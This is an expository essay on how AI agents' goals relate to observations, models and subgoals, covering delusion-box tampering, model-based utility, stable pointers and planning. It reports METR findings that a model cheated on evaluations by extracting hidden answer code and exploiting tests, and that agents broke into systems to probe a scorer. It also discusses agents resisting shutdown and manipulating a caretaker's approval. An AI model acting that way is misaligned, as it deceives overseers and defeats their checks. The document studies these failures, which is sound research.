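The *goal-seeking agent* judges success from its observations, without a reward channel. Its utility is *u*(*h*) = *g*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which is 1 when the observations so far satisfy the goal and 0 otherwise. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value. In a lamp version, a single bright observation satisfies *g*, and the honest route takes three steps. That route is worth at most 1/8, even if no step fails. The box can supply the bright observation in one step, so if the agent assigns probability *p* to this working, trying the box is worth at least *p*/2. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/4.

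The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. This agent and the goal-seeking agent have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see their surroundings. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and can still see everything else.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* is the exception. Its utility is *u*(*h*) = −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the probability it would have assigned to the history *h* in advance. It gains from observations it didn't expect, because they rule out possible ways the world could be. A sequence it wrote itself rules out very little, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently.

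They offer most of this as "statements" with supporting "arguments", not as theorems. They also conclude that every agent of theirs except the knowledge-seeking one cares inherently only about some inner value and not about its environment. This supports pinyaka less than it seems to, because it depends largely on their definitions. The goal function *g* takes only observations as input, so it must give the same score to a lit lamp and to a torch that produces the same readings. However intelligent the rest of the agent is, it can't prefer the lamp. The result covers goals about observations and leaves open what happens with other kinds of goal. The knowledge-seeking agent is little help to somebody who wants a light on, because it would press the switch only to find out what happened.

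### Scoring the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their surroundings to obtain reward whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. He proposed an *observation-utility maximiser* in their place. For each possible action, a reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards in every possible history and weights the total by how probable that history is:

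V(*a*) = Σ (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ) × P(*h* | *a*)

Dewey replaces the rewards with a utility function that the agent applies to the history itself:

V(*a*) = Σ *U*(*h*) × P(*h* | *a*)

Here *h* runs to the last step, *m*, and the agent receives no outside reward that it could seize. Demski has compared the change to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises "whatever the scoring module puts out", so a tampered module counts as a success. Dewey's agent uses its present scoring module to judge a future in which somebody tampers with that module, and it gives that future a low score.

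The history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the designer can use it to rule out the torch. *U* could be 1 for a bright reading that follows a press of the switch, and 0 for one that follows a use of the torch. A robot with this function goes to the switch. But the rule covers only the tricks the designer thought of. If the robot presses the switch, sees that the bulb is dead and then holds a burning match to the sensor, the history contains a press followed by a bright reading, so *U* is still 1.

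Choosing Dewey's form therefore guarantees nothing until someone has chosen *U*. Dewey pointed out that the form can describe any agent's behaviour. If *U* is 1 for histories in which every action is the one a given agent would have taken, and 0 for all others, an observation-utility maximiser with that *U* behaves exactly like that agent. So even the robot that always grabs the torch is an observation-utility maximiser for some utility function.

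Dewey also lets the agent be unsure of its utility function. It keeps a pool of candidates and weights each by how probable the history makes it:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over candidates. Suppose the lamp robot assigns probability 0.8 to "the lamp should be lit" and 0.2 to "the reading should be bright", and nothing it does now would change those probabilities. The switch is worth 0.9 under both candidates. The torch is worth 0 under the lamp candidate and 0.99 under the reading candidate, so its overall value is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The robot therefore goes to the switch. It would take the torch only if it assigned the reading candidate a probability above about 0.91.

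### Scoring the modelled lamp

Ideally a program would compute its utility from the actual state of the world, but no program has access to that. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed computing it from the agent's learned model of the world instead. His example is his dogs, who were out of his sight and hearing as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. His concern was for the dogs in his mental model, built from past observations, rather than for anything he could see or hear at the time. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

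Hibbard's agent first finds the single model *q* that best explains its history of actions and observations, with a preference for simpler models. The model contains internal states, some of which the agent can infer but not observe directly. The agent scores each possible sequence *z* of internal states and takes the average, weighted by how probable each sequence is:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

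For the lamp robot the only internal state that matters is whether the lamp is lit, so the formula reduces to *u*(*h*) = P(lit | *h*, *q*). Now let the sensor make mistakes. It reads bright for 98% of lit lamps and, because of sunlight, for 5% of dark ones. The robot presses the switch, which works nine times in ten. If the reading is then bright, the probability that the lamp is lit is

(0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.882 / 0.887 ≈ 0.994

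If the reading is dark, the probability that the switch worked is 0.018 / 0.113, or about 0.159. A bright reading has probability 0.887 and a dark one 0.113, so the average score of pressing the switch is 0.882 + 0.018 = 0.9, which equals the chance that the switch works.

Probability theory guarantees this match for every action. As long as the robot predicts and interprets its readings with the same model, it can't expect to raise its belief that the lamp is lit by choosing what to read. If it holds up the torch without pressing the switch, it will probably get a bright reading, but it will use its model to attribute the brightness to the torch. The probability that the lamp is lit stays at 0 whatever the sensor shows. This works only because the model takes the robot's actions into account. A program that recorded readings but not actions couldn't tell whether a bright reading came from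 the lamp or the torch.

Hibbard shows that tampering can also harm such an agent. In one of his examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false and takes a new random value every four time steps. The agent scores 1 at each step if it has guessed the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also overwrite its observations with values of its choosing, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it does not tamper with them.

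Hibbard's other example has three variables, two of which the agent can normally observe. The agent scores 1 when its action matches the third, which it can't observe. The variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent could try to work out the pattern once and then stop looking, but its estimates would get worse as slips accumulated. Hibbard proves that this agent, too, won't overwrite its observations.

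The agent's reason for watching its surroundings depends on uncertainty. Hibbard notes that if the surroundings are fully predictable and the agent has learned them accurately, it no longer needs to observe them, and its utility function places no extra value on doing so. It would then have no motive to use the torch or to protect its sensor. He presents the work as a demonstration by two examples, not as a proof for any broad class of agents.

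The four designs with a bearing on the lamp score a history as follows:

| Design | Score of a history *h* | Does it use the torch? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent | *r*ₜ, the latest reward | yes, if it raises the reward |
| Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent | *g*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) | yes, if it works well enough |
| Dewey's observation-utility maximiser | *U*(*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₘ, *o*ₘ) | depends on *U* |
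| Hibbard's model-based agent | Σ P(*z* given *h* and *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*) | no, if *q* tracks the lamp |

Hibbard's score is still a function of actions and observations, so his agent fits Dewey's general form. He adds a way to construct that function. The designer describes the lamp, and the agent uses its learned model to infer which histories contain a lit lamp, so the designer doesn't have to list the torch, the match and every other trick in advance.

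### Does the model track the lamp?

The lamp planner can still go wrong, because the robot learned its model from sensor data. Suppose the model's variable "lamp lit" actually represents brightness at the sensor. The planner then calculates that the torch makes "lamp lit" true with probability 0.99, and picks the torch. Its formula is still Hibbard's, but it behaves just like the reading planner. If nobody held a torch to the sensor during training, the lamp and the reading always agreed, so the training data couldn't have revealed the error.

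Hibbard's examples suggest how a model can learn to separate the two. During a training period, his agent tries overwriting its observations. When it stops, the observations usually resume their old pattern at the point they would have reached anyway, "without losing count". Something other than the observations must have continued the pattern, so the simplest model that fits the data includes separate variables for the surroundings. The lamp robot could learn in the same way. When it takes the torch away from the sensor, the reading drops at once. When it presses the switch, looks away and looks back, the reading is still bright. A model that includes a lamp explains both results more simply than a list of readings does.

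The model needs a variable for the lamp, and the utility function has to refer to that variable. In Hibbard's three-variable example, the designer describes the intended variable as "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches exactly one variable in the learned model. He acknowledges that a description might match no variable or several, and that the agent may then fail or have to keep searching. He expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write descriptions that work.

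In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard also replies to the complaint that his method needs an accurate model. He says an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for errors that show up in ordinary use, but it is weaker for the lamp, because a robot that confuses the lamp with the reading does its job well until there is a torch within reach.

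The robot also has to receive the label for a training example somehow. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that this creates an ambiguity. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, an agent may suppose that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute that supposition. Cohen et al. argue that, given a few assumptions, an advanced agent will then intervene in whatever procedure supplies the data about its goal.

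The uncertain robot from Dewey's scheme could tamper with the reading even though it thinks the wrong interpretation is unlikely. With one action left and a probability of 0.2 on "the reading should be bright", it went to the switch. With two actions, it can go to the switch and then use the torch if the reading stays dark. That plan is worth 0.9 if the lamp is what matters and 0.999 if the reading is, so the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.999 ≈ 0.92. Stopping after the switch is worth 0.9. The robot therefore tampers in case the reading is what matters, because here using the torch doesn't make the lamp less likely to be lit. If tampering spoiled information that the robot needed to keep the lamp lit, stopping after the switch could be worth more.

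Demski calls the general problem "stable pointers to value", which is also the title of a section of *Embedded Agency*. A pointer is whatever connects the agent to the thing its designers care about, such as a description, a sensor or a person's approval. It is stable if the agent keeps pursuing the thing itself even when it could interfere with the connection. Dewey's and Hibbard's designs make the pointer stable once *U* or the description of the lamp is correct, but the designer still has to get it right.

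*The Pointers Problem*, a post that takes its name from Demski's writings, states this in terms of *latent variables*, the quantities in a model that the agent infers rather than observes. What people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, and a machine's model may contain no matching ones. According to the post, the conceptual difficulty is in pointing the machine to what people value, rather than in the values themselves. The lamp is an easy case because a caretaker and a robot can probably both learn to represent it. A goal such as "the room is pleasant to read in" is harder because it depends on a concept that may exist only in the caretaker's model.

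An alternative is to give the robot a short, indirect goal, such as "light the room as the caretaker wants it". A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discusses such *compressed pointers*, which let a machine cooperate with human goals before it has a full description of them. They seem to introduce new problems of tampering and manipulating people. If the robot learns what the caretaker wants from what the caretaker says, the caretaker's answers replace the light sensor as its check on success. If it scores its plans by the answers it predicts, persuading the caretaker to say "that's fine" might be easier than fixing the lamp.

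### Cheating in current evaluations

People who test current AI models also face the torch problem. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

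The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives about 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

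OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, August 2026).

Such behaviour doesn't show which goal is terminal for a model, or whether it has a terminal goal. The scorer in these evaluations belongs to the test, so defeating it is little evidence of how the model checks its own success, if it does. Lamp robots with different goals would hold up the torch. A reading planner would do it, and so would a lamp planner whose model confuses the lamp with the reading. A robot that aims only to keep its battery full would also do it, as a means of getting recharged, if the caretaker recharged it after every bright reading. METR also believes that the prompts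 and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from how the testers described success.

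## How the planner derives subgoals from the goal

A programmer can give the lamp robot the goal "the lamp is lit" without mentioning the key or the door. The planner has to derive from the world-model that the robot needs the door to be open, and that it needs the key to open it.

### Working back from a difference

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early program that could derive subgoals from a goal, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, dates its first version to 1957. The group used it to study the general mechanisms of problem-solving and how people solve problems. GPS works by *means-ends analysis*. It compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that would remove it.

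The program has three types of goal. A *transform* goal is to turn one object into another. A *reduce* goal is to remove a particular difference between two objects. An *apply* goal is to carry out an action, which GPS calls an operator. Each type can create goals of the other types. One of Newell's test problems is to transform the logical formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two formulas have their halves in opposite orders, and one has an "if" where the other has an "or". Swapping the halves removes the first difference, and a rule for rewriting "if" as "or" removes the second. The result is "P or Q, and R", and swapping P and Q gives the target formula.

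For the lamp robot, the programmer could store the connections between differences and actions like this:

| Difference | Actions that remove it | What the action needs |
|---|---|---|
| the lamp is dark | press the switch | an open door |
| the door is locked | unlock it | the key |
| | ram it | nothing |
| the key is on its hook | take the key | nothing |

The top goal is to transform *start* into *lamp lit*. The planner compares the two and finds that the lamp is dark. The table lists one action that lights the lamp, pressing the switch, which requires an open door. The door is locked, so opening it becomes a subgoal. Unlocking it requires the key, so getting the key becomes a further subgoal under opening the door. Taking the key requires nothing else, so the robot can start. It carries out the actions in the reverse of the order the planner found them.

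If the robot could take any of twenty actions at each step, working backwards would let the planner skip most of the 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step sequences. But the table doesn't record how likely each action is to work. A planner that took the first action listed would ram the door if ramming came before unlocking. A better planner would use means-ends analysis to propose plans and expected utility to choose among them. As before, the expected utility is 0.729 for using the key and 0.09 for ramming.

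If the door is already open, the planner still finds that the lamp is dark and that pressing the switch requires an open door, but that requirement is already met, so it never reaches the row about the key. If it rebuilds its plan on each pass round the loop, it drops the key subgoal without a separate instruction. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the everyday example that people don't usually set out for the supermarket when they know it has run out of chocolate.

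### Desirability that depends on a belief

Means-ends analysis finds subgoals but doesn't give them a value. In the goal networks described in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a subgoal B inherits its desirability from its parent goal A, and keeps it only while the program predicts that B will lead to A.

The prediction has to be about cause and effect. The program must believe that B makes A more likely, not just that A often follows B or that seeing B helps predict A. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that has a microphone, a camera and control of a computer monitor. It assigns a loud noise a desirability of 100. One stormy night, the AI detects flashes of light, each followed by a noise within thirty seconds. The brighter the flash, the sooner and louder the noise. The AI knows nothing about lightning, but it has learned that flashing its monitor brightens the room a little.

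It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash produces a noise 95% of the time. The desirability of the noise passes back to the flash:

0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

There is also a 1% chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment. This adds 0.19 to the value of flashing, in the cases where the AI's theory is wrong, for a total of 76.19. It also gives *not* flashing a value of 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95. Flashing the monitor costs 1, so its net advantage is

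76.19 − 0.95 − 1 = 74.24

The AI flashes the monitor. The camera picks up the flash, as expected, but no noise comes. Out of a hundred such cases, the theory would be right and a noise would follow in 76, the theory would be right but no noise would follow in 4, and the theory would be wrong in 20. The silence rules out the 76. The theory is right in only 4 of the remaining 24, so the AI's confidence in it falls from 80% to about 17%. Another silence lowers it to about 1%.

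| Silent flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net advantage of another flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.99 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 |

After two failures the AI stops, without having been programmed with anything like frustration. The net value of flashing is 94.05*p* − 1, where *p* is the AI's confidence in its theory, so flashing stops being worthwhile when *p* drops below about 1.06%. The noise is still worth 100, but the flash has lost its value because the AI no longer believes that flashes cause the noise. Lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, so a flash from a monitor doesn't produce thunder.

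The same arithmetic can make a program very persistent. An AI that values curiosity only as a means need not give it up after a few fruitless attempts. Yudkowsky argues that the programmers can tell it in advance that curiosity rarely succeeds but is enormously valuable when it does. Suppose the AI starts out 98% confident that curiosity succeeds once in a thousand attempts. It then takes 416 failures to lower its confidence to 97%, and 6,086 to lower it to 10%. Each failure is weak evidence because the AI expected almost every attempt to fail, whereas two failures were enough for the monitor, which was supposed to work 95% of the time.

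Yudkowsky thought, but did not prove, that an AI would make the same choices if it also took its future attempts into account. This seems right when one noise is enough, because each failure makes the next attempt look worse. It doesn't hold if the AI values a second noise as much as the first. At 1% confidence, another flash loses 0.06 on average but has about a 0.0095 chance of showing that flashes work. If it does, the next flash would have a net advantage of about 93. The chance of learning this is therefore worth 0.0095 × 93, or about 0.88, which is much more than the 0.06 lost. A program that values each attempt only for its immediate result can therefore drop a subgoal too early.

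### Telling means from side effects

A plan also has effects that serve no goal. For instance, the key may squeak in the lock and wake the caretaker. The robot causes this just as it causes the door to open, so an effect isn't an instrumental goal merely because the robot causes it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

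More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intended *Y* if

E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π̂, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it)

and no smaller part of *Y* would be enough. In the lamp robot, π is the key plan, with an expected utility of 0.729. Let π̂ be the same plan without the first step, so that the robot goes to the door empty-handed. Normally this would be worth 0. But if the key is in the robot's hand whenever π would have put it there, which is nine times in ten, π̂ is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The robot therefore intended to get the key. If the caretaker is sure to wake up anyway, going to the door empty-handed is still worth 0, so the robot didn't intend to wake the caretaker.

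The definition uses a *set* of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons for acting, none of them enough on its own. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Fixing all three outcomes removes her reason to donate. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but fixing that outcome makes no difference to her choice, so she didn't intend it.

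A causal diagram of the lamp robot shows the difference at a glance:

robot's decision → key in hand → door open → lamp lit → utility

A side branch leads from "door open" to "caretaker awake" and ends there. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, so the planner cannot intend to wake the caretaker. Being on such a path is not sufficient, because intention also depends on the probabilities and utilities.

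Like the key, the lamp passes the test, because a robot with a guaranteed lit lamp could just as well stay put. The test thus separates goals from side effects, but not terminal goals from instrumental ones. Those differ in how they affect utility. The key affects it only through the lamp, so a robot that had the key but could never light the lamp would gain nothing. If the designer adds 0.2 to the utility function for holding the key, as in an earlier example, the diagram gets an extra arrow straight from the key to utility.

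Under the formal definition, what the agent intended also depends on how every chance event turned out, and an outcome doesn't count as intended if fixing it wouldn't have helped. Suppose the robot takes the key and opens the door, but the switch then blows the fuse. Fixing the key in that case adds nothing to utility, so by this definition the robot did not intentionally get the key. Most people would say that it did, and that its plan then failed. Ward and colleagues' own example avoids the problem by assuming success. They say that a robot built to fetch coffee intentionally gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off, *if* it succeeds in fetching the coffee.

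They also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour, in which an observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent always takes the best available policy, whatever the observer changes, and only prefers one policy to another when it is strictly better. They tried the behavioural version on the language model GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana", adding that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it dropped that subgoal and moved on to the banana, although the prompt had already told it which word had to come first.

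Another conversation shows how the behavioural version can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably just made the danger more obvious, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Fixing an outcome can change other things that affect the agent's choice, so the observer can't tell which of them made the difference.

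### When one subgoal undoes another

The lamp robot's subgoals form a chain, but planning is harder when achieving one goal can undo another. Suppose the designer wants the lamp lit and the key back on its hook. If the planner starts with the key, the key is already on its hook, so the planner moves on to the lamp. The robot then ends up in the lit room with the key in its hand. Planning for the lamp first fixes this, but some pairs of goals can't be achieved one after the other in either order.

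The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only if no other block is on top of it.

Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". The robot lifts C off A, puts it on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. The planner then turns to "B on C". To move B, the robot has to take A off again, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved. It puts A down, picks up B and stacks it on C. Now A is on the table, and the robot has to pick it up and stack it on B a second time. That makes ten steps, which Cardiff University's *Blocks World* reduces to six by removing the steps that cancel out:

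1. lift C off A
2. put C on the table
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

Starting with "B on C" doesn't help. The robot can stack B on C immediately, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three. To free A, the robot has to take B off C again.

The early planners of the 1970s failed here because, given two subgoals, they made a plan for each and put one after the other. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 10.8* calls such planners *non-interleaved*. In the six-step plan, the solution to one subgoal has to go inside the solution to the other, since steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 serve "A on B" and steps 3 and 4 serve "B on C". Dyer makes the same point in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* with a shorter list of moves. Programs descended from GPS generally had this weakness. Tate (1975) reported in *Interacting Goals and Their Use* that the means-ends problem solvers of the time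 could not solve problems with certain kinds of interaction between goals.

The anomaly also shows that achieving a subgoal can take a robot further from its goal. Once C is on the table, the robot is four steps from the finished tower. If it then stacks A on B, one of the two conditions holds for the first time, but the robot is now six steps away, the same as at the start. A success check that counted the conditions met would register this as progress. Gupta and Nau (1992) describe such cases as ones where achieving one goal or subgoal makes another false as a side effect.

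Sacerdoti's remedy, in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975), was to leave the order of the steps open for as long as possible. In the block example, the planner can list three jobs without an order: clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. It then checks whether any job would interfere with another. Putting A on B covers B, so B has to be moved first. Putting B on C covers C, so C has to come off A before that. These constraints leave only one order: clear A, put B on C, then put A on B.

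### Do instrumental goals come with limits?

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that this dependence of subgoals on one another could make AI safer. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) starts with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go to the shop for some. If the oven melts in the meantime, or the eggs break in the rush to get there, the baker has a problem. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the other things the cake needs.

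In the lamp robot, these constraints follow from the scores. Suppose the robot can grab the key in a way that always works but tears out the lamp's power cable, or take it carefully, which works nine times in ten and leaves the cable alone. If having the key were the terminal goal, grabbing it would score 1 and taking it carefully would score 0.9. With the lamp as the terminal goal, grabbing the key scores 0 and taking it carefully scores 0.729, so the programmer doesn't have to write a rule about cables.

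Wentworth and Lorell then give the example of a restaurant chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. Baking a cake is now one subgoal among others. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, and so avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that any dish might need. Other chefs are working on other subgoals. If the first chef uses some eggs, the chef has to put the rest back where the others will look for them or tell the others where they are. The instrumental goal of baking a cake therefore also comes with constraints to act predictably and keep others informed.

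AI safety researchers often discuss *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals require the same resources. They usually treat it as a danger, because an AI with almost any goal might have a reason to seize money or equipment. Wentworth and Lorell instead see it as a reason to cooperate. Most goals in the restaurant require clean plates, free counter space and money, so a chef with the shared goal would keep these available to everyone instead of hoarding them.

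Wentworth and Lorell see this as close to *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. But the chef considers only people who serve the same terminal goal, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. They therefore ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all. A mind must be able to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps its top-level goals could be instrumental too. Such an AI would try not to obstruct the subgoals that almost everyone shares, whatever their final goals. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a research direction, and propose to work out the exact form of an instrumental goal in various kinds of optimisation problem and to train systems alongside copies of themselves or other systems on shared tasks.

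The first half of the argument is right about a planner that scores whole outcomes, but not about every planner that has subgoals. A non-interleaved planner works on "A on B" without considering anything else, and detects the damage to "B on C" only afterwards. The unstated constraints on a subgoal come from the calculation that connects it to its parent, so a program that leaves out that calculation, or runs out of time for it, has the subgoal without the constraints.

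The proposal to drop terminal goals is harder to defend. If we delete the goal at the top of Yudkowsky's network, the robot still believes that the key opens the door, but it has no reason to open it. Similarly, if nobody has told the chef to care about the restaurant, it needs another reason to keep the counters clear. If that reason is to help people's subgoals go smoothly, and the AI pursues this for its own sake, then helping them is a terminal goal, though perhaps a safer one than most.

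Helping with common subgoals is also unlikely to amount to corrigibility. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists attempts to switch it off. Staying on is an instrumental goal that it derives from its coffee goal, just as it derives the goal of getting beans. If staying on is useful for most goals, an AI that protects widely shared subgoals might protect that one too. Common resources also serve bad purposes, since a clean knife is as useful to a poisoner as to a cook. And people care about some things that are of little use for anything else, such as the view from a window. An AI that looked after only what is widely useful would have no reason to preserve the view.

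### When to give up a subgoal

According to Yudkowsky, a program should recalculate how desirable its subgoals are whenever its beliefs change. This takes time, and a robot that reconsidered its whole plan after every observation might never reach the switch. The robot therefore needs a policy on how long to stick with a subgoal.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent by its beliefs, its desires or goals, and its intentions, which are the goals it has committed to. The paper distinguishes three policies for when an agent drops an intention. An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. With *single-minded* commitment, it also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. With *open-minded* commitment, it keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded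 or the intention is no longer one of its goals.

The lamp robot on its way to the key shows the difference. Suppose either that the key falls down the drain or that the caretaker props the door open:

| Commitment | The key falls down the drain | The caretaker props the door open |
|---|---|---|
| blind | keeps trying to get the key | fetches the key |
| single-minded | gives up the key | fetches the key |
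| open-minded | gives up the key | gives up the key |

The open-minded robot gives up a lost key because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. It is also the only one of the three robots that ignores the key when the door is open. The single-minded robot still pursues the key because it checks whether it can get the key but not whether it still needs it.

Open-minded commitment requires the robot to spend time checking, so it is not always the best choice. Suppose fetching the key takes ten seconds and looking at the door takes one. Looking saves ten seconds if the door is open but takes one second either way, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the door is open exceeds one in ten. The robot should therefore look first if people keep coming and going, but just get the key if the building is quiet.

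David Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes. The holes appeared and later vanished, and the agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. Kinny and Georgeff measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it won. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before it planned again. A *bold* agent finished each plan before making another, while a *cautious* one planned again after every step.

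All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. When planning took a long time, the bold agent did better because the cautious one spent so much time replanning. When planning was quick and the world changed rapidly, the cautious agent did better because it detected sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that responded to particular events. A bold agent improved if it dropped its plan as soon as its target hole disappeared, which avoids much of the time spent on constant replanning.

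The lamp robot could use the same method and reconsider whether to get the key only when it sees the door open or the key fall. But it has to store the link between the key and the door to know that an open door is relevant. If it remembers only that it should get the key, and not what the key is for, it can tell when the key is out of reach but not when the key has become useless.

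## Stored value estimates and what behaviour can reveal

A robot that stores a link between the key and the door has a record of what the key is for. Many programs instead store only a single number for each state, called the value estimate, and choose actions that lead to states with high numbers. The number is quick to use but hard to interpret, because it doesn't record what the state is good for.

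### Where the search stops

Chess programs need such numbers because they can't search to the end of the game. Suppose every position offers thirty legal moves. Looking three turns ahead, with both players moving in each turn, means examining 30⁶ = 729 million lines of play. Looking forty turns ahead means examining 30⁸⁰ lines, a number with 119 digits. A program that scored only checkmates would therefore give almost every opening move the same score and have to choose at random.

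The simple chess program in the Alignment Forum wiki entry cannot search the whole game, so it counts pieces at the point where its search stops. The player with more pieces usually wins, which makes the count a rough substitute for searching the rest of the game. The count can mislead: a program that searches three turns ahead may take a bishop and then lose to a checkmate on the fifth turn. A program that could search the whole game would not need the count.

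The lamp robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every action now works. The robot gets a reward of 1 for lighting the lamp, which ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, give a formula for how a planner that looks *d* steps ahead scores an action *a* in a state *s*:

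Q_d(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × max Q_(d−1)(*s′*, *a′*)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, and "max" picks the best next action *a′*. Q₀ is 0 everywhere, which means that the planner counts nothing beyond its last step. For the lamp robot, the best action in each state gets these scores:

| Steps ahead | *start* | *has key* | *door open* |
|---|---|---|---|
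| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each row follows from the one above. With two steps, for example, unlocking the door from *has key* scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Looking further than three steps changes nothing, so the last row gives the true values of the states. They satisfy the *value equation*, which has the same form without a limit on depth:

V(*s*) = max Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × V(*s′*)]

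Here "max" picks the best action *a*. V counts only reward that is still to come, so the value of *lamp lit* is 0. It was 1 in the robot's first table of value estimates, because that table gave the chance that the lamp ends up lit.

A robot that looks one step ahead and stores nothing has no reason to take the key, since every action in *start* scores 0. If it stores V and adds γ × V(*s′*) where its search stops, taking the key scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and waiting scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. With an accurate table, it therefore takes the key, as it would if it searched three steps ahead without stored values.

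### Paying the estimate out as reward

The designer could also give the robot this guidance as extra reward for each step. The danger is that extra reward can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward never does. The designer picks any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, and then adds the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

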